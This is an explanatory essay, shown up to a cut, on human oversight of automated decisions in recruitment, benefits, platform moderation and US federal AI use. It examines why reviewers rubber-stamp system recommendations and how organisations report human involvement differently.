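# Human oversight of automated decisions: why it differs between organisations and how that leads to unfair outcomes

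## What counts as human oversight of an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes outright, or in effect determines through a score, a flag or a recommendation. Employers use such software to sort job applications, benefit agencies to assess claims, and insurers to price policies. Human oversight is everything people do to supervise such a system, from its design to the handling of appeals. The organisation that uses the system is its deployer, and the developer that built it is often a different company.

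Much of the vocabulary comes from two regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data. The ICO has become the Information Commission but keeps its acronym (National Law Review, *The ICO’s New Name and Governance Structure*). Most of the ICO definitions below come from draft guidance of 31 March 2026, on which the ICO (2026) took comments until 29 May.

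### From data to decision

For example, a job applicant might fill in an online form, answer some written questions and sit a short skills test. A tool that the employer bought from a developer analyses the answers and produces a suitability score, using weights that the recruiter chose for qualities such as adaptability. (The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes this arrangement as common.) Here the score is low and the dashboard shows it in red, which is an adverse recommendation, meaning an output that goes against the person. A hiring manager opens the dashboard, selects the red group and clicks "reject", and the applicant gets a rejection email the same evening.

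The score is a form of profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about an individual. In the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), the regulator warns that profiling always carries a margin of error, because a pattern that holds for most people may not hold for a given individual.

A benefit claim follows the same steps. The system takes in income records and details of the declared household, then produces an entitlement or a fraud flag, and a payment starts, stops or never arrives. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICO does set aside cases in which a person fixes a simple rule in advance and the machine only applies it, as when a shop's system rejects a type of card that the shop has chosen not to accept. In those cases, the person made the decision. But a simple rule still gives a wrong answer when the record it relies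 on is out of date, and the person affected may not care much whether a human or a machine made the decision.

### Where a person can act

People shape the outcome before anyone applies. Recruiters and psychologists help configure the scoring, and someone sets the threshold between red and amber. The ICO does not count this design work as human involvement in the decision, because it happens long before there is an applicant and cannot change a specific result. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) does count setting limits in advance as supervising a system, provided that the people who set them can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits.

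Human review is a person's check of an individual decision before it takes effect, after the system has produced a score but before the email announcing the decision is sent. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats supervision at this stage as potentially the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm.

Someone can also review the totals after the decisions have taken effect. An auditor who compares a year of rejections might discover that the tool turns down older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, which no manager could see from a single file. But the EDPS points out that reviewing a sample of past decisions finds errors only after they have done harm, and that people outside the sample may never learn of a mistake. If the employer holds the whole batch back until someone has checked it, Baum and Laux would class the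 check as review before the decision, because no decision has taken effect yet, however many hours have passed.

Finally, the applicant can appeal. The ICO calls a check made while the organisation is deciding "human involvement", and a check made after a solely automated decision, at the affected person's request, "human intervention". Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises giving the appeal reviewer all the data that the system used, along with any new evidence from the person. It also advises deployers to track how often these reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. Appeals can therefore inform the monitoring of totals, but they help only the people who know about them and have the energy to use them.

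Of these four points, only review and appeal can change this applicant's result, and only review can prevent the rejection.

### Decision support or decision?

Software provides decision support when a person actually makes the decision and treats the output as one input among several. UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter on the UK's main data protection law, gives a workplace example of each. In the example of a human decision, a clocking-in system flags an employee for frequent lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. In the solely automated example, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the rate of pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the figure.

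Decisions are hard to classify when a person is involved but does very little. The ICO describes a hiring manager who is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. It contrasts this manager with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides on each person. Both could be using the same software, so the classification applies to each decision rather than to the software, and one recruitment round can include both kinds of decision.

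The recruiter in the ICO's contrasting example performs meaningful review because she considers the case and has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result. The manager who glances at the red group performs nominal review, applying the system's output without considering the case. In an earlier version of the guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO based the distinction on whether someone "weighs up and interprets" the result before applying it. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. It advises deployers to presume that the process is automated, and to supervise it accordingly, where staff rely heavily on those recommendations.

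### The approve button

A compulsory click does not settle whether a decision has human oversight, even though no rejection can be sent without it. Baum and Laux distinguish two positions that a person can occupy. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs by default but they can step in to stop or change it. If our hiring manager goes on holiday, the rejections pile up unsent if the manager is in the loop, but still go out at midnight if the manager is on the loop.

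Someone who must click "approve" on every case is plainly a gate. But being necessary to a process is different from supervising it, and Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom the organisation has prepared, and put in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who approves everything without judgment fails that test while remaining causally indispensable. It follows, on their account, that a well-prepared person at the switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. (Their usage is stricter than the ordinary one, in which a manager who carefully decides each case is also exercising oversight. They would say that the manager is running the process, and that one person can hold both roles at some cost in critical distance.)

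It also matters what the button can do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a device from the theory of computation, a machine that pauses at certain points to consult an outside source, and put a human in the place of that source. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. Stopping the machine with no output does not count. This yields three arrangements:

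- In trivial monitoring the machine asks no real queries, so the person can let it proceed or halt it and nothing else.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- In involved interaction there are several real queries, with the machine doing further work between them.

A benefit claimant who has been wrongly refused needs an official who can correct the decision, because one who can only halt it can block the refusal but cannot get the claimant paid. Chiodo and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from outside which arrangement an organisation has, since a machine can prompt a person for answers that have no effect on its decision. Even when the answers can affect the decision, the person may not have thought about them.

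### What a reviewer needs

In its recruitment report, the ICO asks whether the reviewer has the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision. Its draft guidance adds that the reviewer must take the relevant data into account. The EDPS also considers whether the reviewer has enough time.

Authority means that a reviewer's change to an outcome stands. Reviewers may have this authority under the rules but not in practice. The EDPS cites Poland's public employment services, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

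Discretion concerns the grounds on which a reviewer may disagree with an automated decision. The ICO lists it alongside authority without defining either, but a reviewer can have authority and little discretion. For example, a caseworker might have the power to cancel a fraud flag but be instructed to do so only when the system has matched the wrong person. Discretion still has limits. Where a case has no clear right answer, the EDPS wants reviewers to have criteria for judging what a good decision would be.

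The ICO takes competence to mean an understanding of the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on real examples of the system's failures, because this can reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For some systems, reviewers also need knowledge of the field. A person who knows nothing about lending will struggle to challenge a credit score, however well they understand the software.

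To check the decision about our applicant, a reviewer needs to see the written answers and the CV as well as the colour on the dashboard. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell whether it is right. An explanation generated alongside the score helps less than one might expect. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can give people false confidence in a flawed result.

The EDPS observes that the time needed for a review depends on the judgment required. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. Dividing the available time by the number of cases is often enough to show that a workload is impossible. A manager who has to review 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, before any breaks.

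The EDPS also lists a condition drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues, that the reviewer must intend to fulfil the purpose of the role. Someone with all the resources above may still care mainly about clearing the queue. Apart from this intention, the deployer can provide most of what a reviewer needs. Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways human checks fail into five categories. They put too little power and too little reaction time under workflow design, and insufficient training under the interface between person and machine. Only one category, the human component, covers fatigue, bias and lack of courage.

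### Four quantities

The ICO and the EDPS use "meaningful" somewhat differently. The ICO looks at what the reviewer can do and does, while the EDPS treats involvement as meaningful when it improves the quality of the decisions. A conscientious reviewer who reads the whole file and still misses the error would satisfy the ICO's criteria without improving the decision. It helps to measure how often proper review happens separately from how well it works. Four quantities cover both, illustrated here with invented numbers for a tool that recommends 1,000 rejections.

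| Symbol | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of adverse recommendations that are wrong | e = 0.10: 100 of the 1,000 are wrong |
| r | Share of adverse recommendations that get meaningful review | r = 0.20: managers properly review 200 |
| d | Share of the wrong ones under such review that the reviewer catches | d = 0.50: of 20 wrong ones reviewed, managers catch 10 |
| f | Share of the correct ones under such review that the reviewer wrongly overturns | f = 0.05: of 180 correct ones reviewed, managers overturn 9 |

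The last two rows assume that the 200 reviewed cases contain the same proportion of errors as the rest. Of the 100 wrong rejections, 90 still go out. The managers change 19 recommendations, so the override rate (the share of system recommendations that reviewers change) is 1.9%. Nearly half of those changes were mistakes, but nobody could tell that from the override rate alone.

A recommendation is "wrong" if the organisation's own criteria, applied properly to accurate facts, would have produced a different result. For a benefit claim, the entitlement rules often show whether a recommendation was wrong. In hiring, nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so any value of e is an estimate and probably a contestable one. This definition also does not count unfair criteria as errors, so a tool that faithfully applies a discriminatory standard could have an e close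 to zero. Reviewers who apply the same standard will not correct the unfairness, and the EDPS says that oversight cannot make up for a system with inherent flaws.

All four quantities concern only adverse recommendations, so the attention a manager gives to promising candidates does not increase r. In the ICO's example, r is zero for the people in the red group, even though the manager may spend hours reading other applications.

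## How much does human review differ between organisations?

The obvious way to compare organisations is by r, the share of adverse recommendations that get meaningful review, but they rarely publish it. This section therefore uses less direct evidence: what British employers told their regulator, how social media platforms label their moderation decisions in an EU database, and what US federal agencies report about their uses of AI. (Insurers also differ from one another, as do police forces.) All three sources are largely self-reported, but each can be checked against other evidence.

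### Employers in the UK

The example with the red, amber and green candidates comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026. ICO staff talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or an investigation. The ICO names no employers or tools, and it looked at processes rather than outcomes (*Key findings* chapter), so nobody checked which rejections were wrong.

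A sample like this could mislead in either direction. Employers who are willing to talk to their regulator may be more careful than most, but the ICO was interested in automation and may have talked to the heavier users of it.

Most of the employers believed they were using the tools for decision support. They typically required hiring managers to look at scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who went through to the next stage, and they argued that this made it a human decision. The ICO concluded that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show what stopped managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and in some cases nobody intervened at all. The ICO gives no counts for "most"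 or "frequently", and its executive summary is more cautious, describing "many" employers as "likely" to be relying on solely automated decisions.

An employer could be sincere about this and still be wrong. In the red, amber and green example, suppose that 400 people apply and the tool marks 60 of them green, 140 amber and 200 red (these numbers are invented). The manager reads the answers of all 60 green candidates and 70 of the amber ones, then glances at the red list and rejects everyone on it.

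The employer can truthfully say that its policy requires a review of every score, that a manager clicked on every rejection, and that the manager read 130 applications. But if the tool was wrong about one red candidate in ten, 20 people get a rejection that the employer's own criteria do not support. The manager cannot catch these errors, however skilled, because nobody reads the red candidates' answers. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, since a candidate just above the line between red and amber has an even chance of having their answers read, while a candidate just below it has none.

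The ICO found that employers were inconsistent in how they reviewed candidates, even within a single hiring round. It now expects them either to give every candidate meaningful review or to apply the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions. Employers also differ from one another. Wiggin, a law firm, quotes the ICO's finding that they automate with "varying levels of sophistication and intensity". The ICO did not rank employers or place them on a scale.

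There is no direct count of employers making automated decisions about candidates, and the closest figure is the number that promised to change. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making such decisions, and that they committed to act on its recommendations. The ICO's *Next steps* says that 16 employers had "already confirmed" that they would act, so there may have been others that had not replied. In either case, the 16 came from a group of 30-odd volunteers, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common the practice is among British employers.

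The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. A vendor's survey is weak evidence, but these respondents openly described something that most of the ICO's volunteers thought they were not doing. Developers may not have intended their tools to be used this way. In earlier work on companies that build recruitment tools, the ICO noted that many did not design or market suitability scores for making decisions.

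### Social media platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's content to give the user a reason. The platform must also send a record of the decision, called a statement of reasons, to a public database run by the European Commission. In each record, the platform reports whether it used automation to detect the content and whether its decision was fully, partially or not automated.

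In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. Most of these decisions are about posts rather than people's jobs or benefits, and many are trivial. They still provide the largest comparison available, because there are so many of them and hundreds of organisations fill in the same form.

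Individual platforms vary widely around that average. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated, after detection by people. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual. Taken literally, these labels would mean that a person was involved in about one in eleven of TikTok's decisions and practically every decision on X.

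X's description of its moderation as manual should not be read literally. X made practically every decision on the same day that the user posted the content. In a manual process, someone would have to notice and report each post, and a moderator would have to reach it in the queue, read it and decide, almost always that same day. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. X also classed almost all of its roughly 218,000 items as synthetic media and only a few dozen as text, which is odd for a platform that consists largely of text.

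In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight platforms, covering September 2023 to January 2024. They noted that other researchers had already found that X claimed purely manual moderation in the database while acknowledging automated tools in its transparency reports. They also found that automation was associated with faster decisions across the eight platforms. X's entries are labelled as manual but are as fast as an automated process.

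Pinterest's entries are harder to judge. It submitted 169 million statements in 184 days. If a person took part in 99% of those decisions, people handled about 910,000 a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take roughly 950 moderators working eight-hour shifts every day, which is a lot but not impossible. The volume is strange, however. Pinterest produced about two statements per monthly user, which is twice TikTok's rate and four times Pinterest's own rate when the database was new. The median time between a user posting something and Pinterest acting on it was 372 days. These figures would fit a system in which a person judges an image once and software applies that judgment to every old copy. "Partially automated" might be a fair label for that, but nobody would have looked at most of the individual posts.

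The other way to check these labels is to compare them with the transparency reports that large platforms must also publish. These reports give totals for the same period and have had to follow a common template since 1 July 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources, which should describe the same activity. Pinterest's transparency report shows very high levels of solely automated moderation. Facebook and Instagram also report extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports, yet neither marked any decision in the database as fully automated. TikTok is the main exception, with fairly similar levels of automation in both sources.

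Even the number of decisions often doesn't match. The table shows actions that each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. These actions make up most moderation. The last column is each platform's own figure for the precision of its automated systems, meaning the share of items they identified as violations that really were violations.

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in its own report (millions) | Reported precision |
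|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 96.0% |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 97.0% |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 97.6% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 96.0% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 94.0% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 98.0% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 | 29.95 | 86.4% |
| X | none | 20.87 | 99.8% |

X sends the database only its decisions about illegal content, so its "manual" label covers about 1% of its moderation. YouTube's entries for ordinary user content cover an even smaller share. Ranking these platforms by their database labels therefore compares most of TikTok's moderation with a small fraction of X's.

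The precision column seems to give the error rate from the previous section. If a platform acts on everything its system identifies, then e, the share of adverse recommendations that are wrong, is 100% minus the precision. That gives 0.2% for X, 2.4% for TikTok and almost 14% for YouTube. If TikTok's rate applied to the 154 million decisions it marked as fully automated, about 3.7 million of them would be wrong, and no person could have caught the mistakes beforehand.

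I would not lean on these figures.

YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for ads. Under the usual definition of recall, the first figure would mean that YouTube's systems miss nearly every violation. No company could run a video site that way, so YouTube presumably calculates recall differently. The other platforms may also use their own methods, and each decided what counted as a correct answer.

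Appeals should help with this comparison, because they show how often a platform reverses a decision after a second look. In the new reports, platforms give the outcomes of users' complaints, including a category for appeals that never led to a new decision, for instance because the user withdrew. Only Pinterest reported partial reversals, which made up 0.5% of its outcomes. The reversal rate (the share of decisions overturned later) depends on whether appeals without a new decision are counted. If a platform receives 1,000 appeals, closes 300 without a new decision and reverses 210, its reversal rate is 21% of all appeals but 30% of those it decided. Both rates describe only the users who appealed, who probably had better cases than those who did not.

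A detail in the reports resembles the ICO's case study. Snapchat states that it uses no automated means to review notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations officially recognised as experts in illegal content. It reported 407 actions prompted by these notices and nearly 20 million taken on its own initiative. Whether a person looks at a Snapchat user's post can therefore depend on who complained about it.

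### Federal agencies in the US

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, though the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules and combines the inventories into one file. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* leaves out most basic and applied research and lets agencies report routine office uses, such as sorting email, as a group.

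A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test each high-impact use, assess and monitor its effects, train the staff who operate the AI, and provide a fail-safe and a way to appeal. They had to stop any high-impact use that didn't meet these requirements.

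Agencies differ greatly in how often they apply the "high-impact" label. The counts and percentages below are based on AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally built from OMB's file. The tally matches Government Executive's figures for the size of the five largest inventories and its figure for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), but its agency rows add up to 443 high-impact uses rather than 445.

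| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| State | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Treasury | 129 | 4 | 3% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this spread reflects what the agencies do. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA says it has a single entry because most of its AI is still in research. The gap between the VA and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is harder to explain. One would expect the VA to have more high-impact uses, since it runs hospitals while HHS mostly funds and regulates health care. Still, HHS listed 89 uses in health and medicine, according to Brookings' *Assessing the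 state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), so it is surprising that it considers only two of its 447 uses high-impact.

The phrase "principal basis" probably accounts for part of the variation. In OMB's file, agencies listed 110 uses as presumed to be high-impact but determined not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the data for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, pointed out that these systems usually inform a person, so it can be very hard to tell what the principal basis was. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

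The British employers made much the same argument. If a person makes the final decision, the organisation can describe the software as support, and the duties for automated decisions no longer apply. This argument is hard to reconcile with the federal rules. According to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, agencies were supposed to judge the AI's output and its risks whether or not a human oversaw the decision.

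The Biden administration's test was broader and covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories to see the effect of the change. Of the uses that had carried the older risk labels, 175 (85%) became high-impact and 32 were left with no special status. The 32 include machine learning that triages threats arriving at FBI field offices, and nine of them were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The stated reason for more than half of the downgrades was again the principal basis test. Eight uses without the older labels became high-impact, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

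The 32 are a small share of the matched uses, and Brookings interprets the overall result as a sign of consistency. Still, an FBI tool that ranks tips by urgency can determine which ones an agent reads first, and the new label doesn't show whether anyone checks the lowest-ranked ones.

More reclassifications followed around the April deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from both of the deployed uses that had it, which were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system. General office assistants may well never have needed the label, so reclassification is not in itself evidence of evasion, but it does exempt a use from all of the risk management requirements.

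Short of a full exemption, an agency's chief AI officer may waive particular requirements for a particular use, after finding in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. FedScoop found that 17 of 20 agency compliance plans from 2025 described a waiver process, but no agency confirmed having used one. By April 2026 FedScoop had found one waiver, at the Department of Energy. It lifted the requirement for independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact. Waivers therefore explain almost none of the difference between agencies.

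In AI Analytics' tally of the 445 high-impact uses, agencies reported having established operator training for 45, monitoring for 40 and an appeal process for 16. Each safeguard was in progress for another 78 to 87 uses. Agencies said an appeal process did not apply to 34 uses, in some cases because the law rules one out. They gave no answer for about 317 uses.

AI Analytics' tally of blank answers counts uses, not agencies, so it does not support the claim that seven in ten agencies have said nothing. Some of the blanks may not be omissions, because OMB requires these answers only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The VA had 90 of these in April, and its other 125 or so high-impact uses may have been in development, in a pilot or retired. The figures for the roughly 128 uses for which agencies did answer are more informative. One in eight had an established appeal process, and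 about a third had established training.

Brookings correctly counted only deployed high-impact uses, and still found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. That figure is hard to reconcile with the VA's updated inventory, which had entries in all nine risk management fields for its 90 deployed uses. The VA also told FedScoop that it had complied with the requirements. If fewer than 15% of deployed uses were complete, there could be at most 66 complete ones even if all 445 high-impact uses had been deployed, which is fewer than the VA's 90 alone. Brookings must have used an earlier version of the data or a stricter definition of complete.

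Compliance at other agencies varied in April. The Department of Labor reported that its one high-impact use, which removes personal information from documents, met every requirement. The State Department had two remaining high-impact uses, with no information about an appeal process for either. NASA was still developing monitoring for its one use and had not completed an independent review. Justice and Homeland Security, which together have 169 high-impact uses, had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph a person and look for a match in a biometric database.

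### Differences in review and differences in reporting

Some of the gaps above come from how agencies report their AI use. NASA listed 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development and that its actual use had seen no major change. The VA had 174 high-impact tools in February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and 215 in the file that OMB last updated in April. The EPA first released its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) in February and revised the files in April and May. According to Brookings, some offices are unsure what to report, and missing identification numbers make it hard to follow a use from one year to the next.

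YouTube's advertising decisions are a particularly clean example, because the number of decisions barely differs between its two accounts: 48.98 million in the database and 48.25 million in its own report. These are almost certainly the same decisions. Yet the share involving automation differs enormously. Trujillo and colleagues measure the gap with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions p₁ and p₂:

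h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|

It runs from 0, when the proportions are equal, to π, when one is 0% and the other 100%. For YouTube's ads h is 1.5, which is the distance between 16% and 84%. If one company can describe the same decisions that differently in two places, a similar gap between two companies may not reflect any difference in how they review. (Their result for Pinterest, the largest gap of all, is puzzling. They counted partially automated decisions as automated for this comparison, which should have closed most of it.)

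The differences that hold up under this kind of check are mostly smaller in scale and better observed. The ICO's red and green candidates had the same manager, tool and policy, so reporting conventions can't explain why only some of them got a proper reading. Nor can they explain the differences between Polish job centres, where advisers worked under one set of rules but some local managers discouraged overrides. Among the platforms, TikTok's heavy automation is believable because both of its reports show it.

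Where a second source exists, it usually shows less human involvement than the first. The ICO found rubber-stamping where employers had described decision support. Pinterest, YouTube, LinkedIn, Facebook and Instagram show more automation in their own reports than in the database. Employers and federal agencies have an obvious incentive to overstate human involvement, since they have fewer duties if a human is the decision-maker on paper. It is less clear what a platform gains by labelling a decision as manual in one place and automated in another, and disorganisation may be enough to explain it. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two sets of figures.

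The federal inventory has no second source of this kind. None of its nine risk management fields records whether a person examines individual cases, how long that person has, or how often they change the result. A veteran can learn from the VA's inventory that the staff who operate a tool have been trained, but not whether any of them will read the file before the decision takes effect.

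## Why do reviewers approve what the system recommends?

### Time

Whether a reviewer reads a file depends first on how much time they have for it. Suppose a system produces 3,000 adverse recommendations a day, and the deployer employs five reviewers who each work 420 minutes. Together they have 2,100 minutes, or 42 seconds per case. That is only long enough to open the record, look at the score and approve the recommendation.

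The same arithmetic puts a ceiling on r, the share of adverse recommendations that get meaningful review. Call the number of reviewers n, the minutes each of them has m, the number of cases c, and the minutes that a proper review takes T. Then

r ≤ (n × m) / (c × T)

If a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviewers have time to properly review at most 7% of the files (2,100 of the 30,000 minutes needed). They could read 210 files carefully and approve the other 2,790 without a proper review, or they could glance at all 3,000. Reading every file carefully would take 72 reviewers. A second deployer with the same software and five equally conscientious reviewers, but only 210 cases a day, could read every file carefully.

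Ten minutes is too little for some files. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a trial of software that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Officials with a summary got through the interview transcript 23 minutes faster than officials without one, a saving of 32%. That implies about 72 minutes for an unaided reading, at which rate our five reviewers would finish 29 cases a day. (Participants logged their own times, and an asylum claim is heavier than most job applications.)

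Counsellors in Polish job centres had only a few minutes to interview each job seeker. Software sorted job seekers into three support categories, or profiles, by scoring the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor was supposed to ask the other 16 questions in an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor in 2014, and that the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. The researchers suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions.

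Counsellors spent those minutes producing the score. A counsellor who also wanted to judge whether the resulting profile made sense had to find more time while the next person waited.

### Effort and blame

Besides lack of time, reviewers have another reason to approve recommendations: disagreeing with a system often takes more work and invites more scrutiny than agreeing with it. A Polish counsellor could accept a profile as it stood, but had to type a justification to change it, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a reminder that it registered every change.

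Counsellors altered 0.58% of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, attributes this mostly to lack of time, but adds that staff also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. That fear was reasonable because the system recorded each change and the reason for it, while a wrong profile that a counsellor accepted looked like the software's error, and the unemployed person had no procedure for appealing against it. So the safest course was to agree, even when the profile looked doubtful.

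The ministry's guidance allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude did not match their answers, and it described the unemployed as likely to give false answers to get services. Counsellors could still use the override to help someone, but the training materials presented it partly as a way to guard against cheating.

Counsellors had a good deal of influence over the answers, so the 0.58% does not mean that the software decided the other 99.42% of cases alone. The software offered 22 reasons why a person might find it hard to take up work, and homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was the lack of an address. Another tactic was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, the one with the least help,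 whatever the scoring produced. Counsellors who know which answers lead to which profile can settle the outcome without overriding the software, and this influence does not appear in the override rate.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) returned to the question in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, using interviews, documents and statistics. They report that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it instead of openly correcting it. Many of these counsellors did not trust the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve recommendations because they trust machines.

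The same issue arises in a current dispute over a British immigration tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). IPIC applies a set of rules to Home Office records and recommends which case an official should take up next and for what action. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

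The first difference adds up over a day. Suppose an official has doubts about 20 recommendations and each explanation takes two minutes to write. Acting on those doubts takes 40 minutes, nearly a tenth of a 420-minute day, while ignoring them takes no extra time. Because of the second difference, an official who wrongly rejects a recommendation has more time to reconsider than one who wrongly accepts it.

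Asking for an explanation helps managers spot arbitrary rejections and helps whoever maintains the rules find errors in them. An organisation could get both benefits and remove the imbalance by asking for a reason whether reviewers approve or reject a recommendation, but with 42 seconds a case, reviewers would soon resort to stock phrases.

The Home Office's fullest reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on one of the information requests. The department told the regulator that:

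- it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is inappropriate, and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections;
- accepting a recommendation does not make the action happen, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system;
- IPIC only suggests which case to progress, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

The second point is partly persuasive, because accepting a recommendation also creates work, so rejecting it isn't always more laborious. But enforcement is part of an official's ordinary job, while writing a justification is an extra task only for officials who reject a recommendation. The lack of targets removes one possible pressure to accept, but it doesn't remove that extra task. The two sides disagree about the facts on the third point. Privacy International says the training materials refer to bail conditions and deportations,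 while the ICO looked at the documents and agreed with the Home Office about the tool's scope.

The ICO also accepted that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool". But it was deciding whether freedom of information law allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of its documents, a question it could settle without observing officials at work.

Privacy International filed a complaint under data protection law with the ICO on 18 August 2025, which it summarises in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025). The complaint also covers a related tool for reviewing whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The group says reviewers can accept or reject that tool's recommendation but have no wider discretion, and that an automated "harm score" sets the minimum period on the tag. The Home Office carried out more than 1,700 reviews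 with the tool in 80 days of 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. Privacy International's case page, *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), still listed no outcome in March 2026, so these remain a campaign group's allegations, although they are based on the Home Office's own manuals. The rate at which officials override IPIC would help to test them, especially if the Home Office compared officials who had to write explanations with those who did not.

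### What the reviewer can see

A diligent reviewer with plenty of time will still approve a wrong score if the dashboard leaves out the one document that contradicts it.

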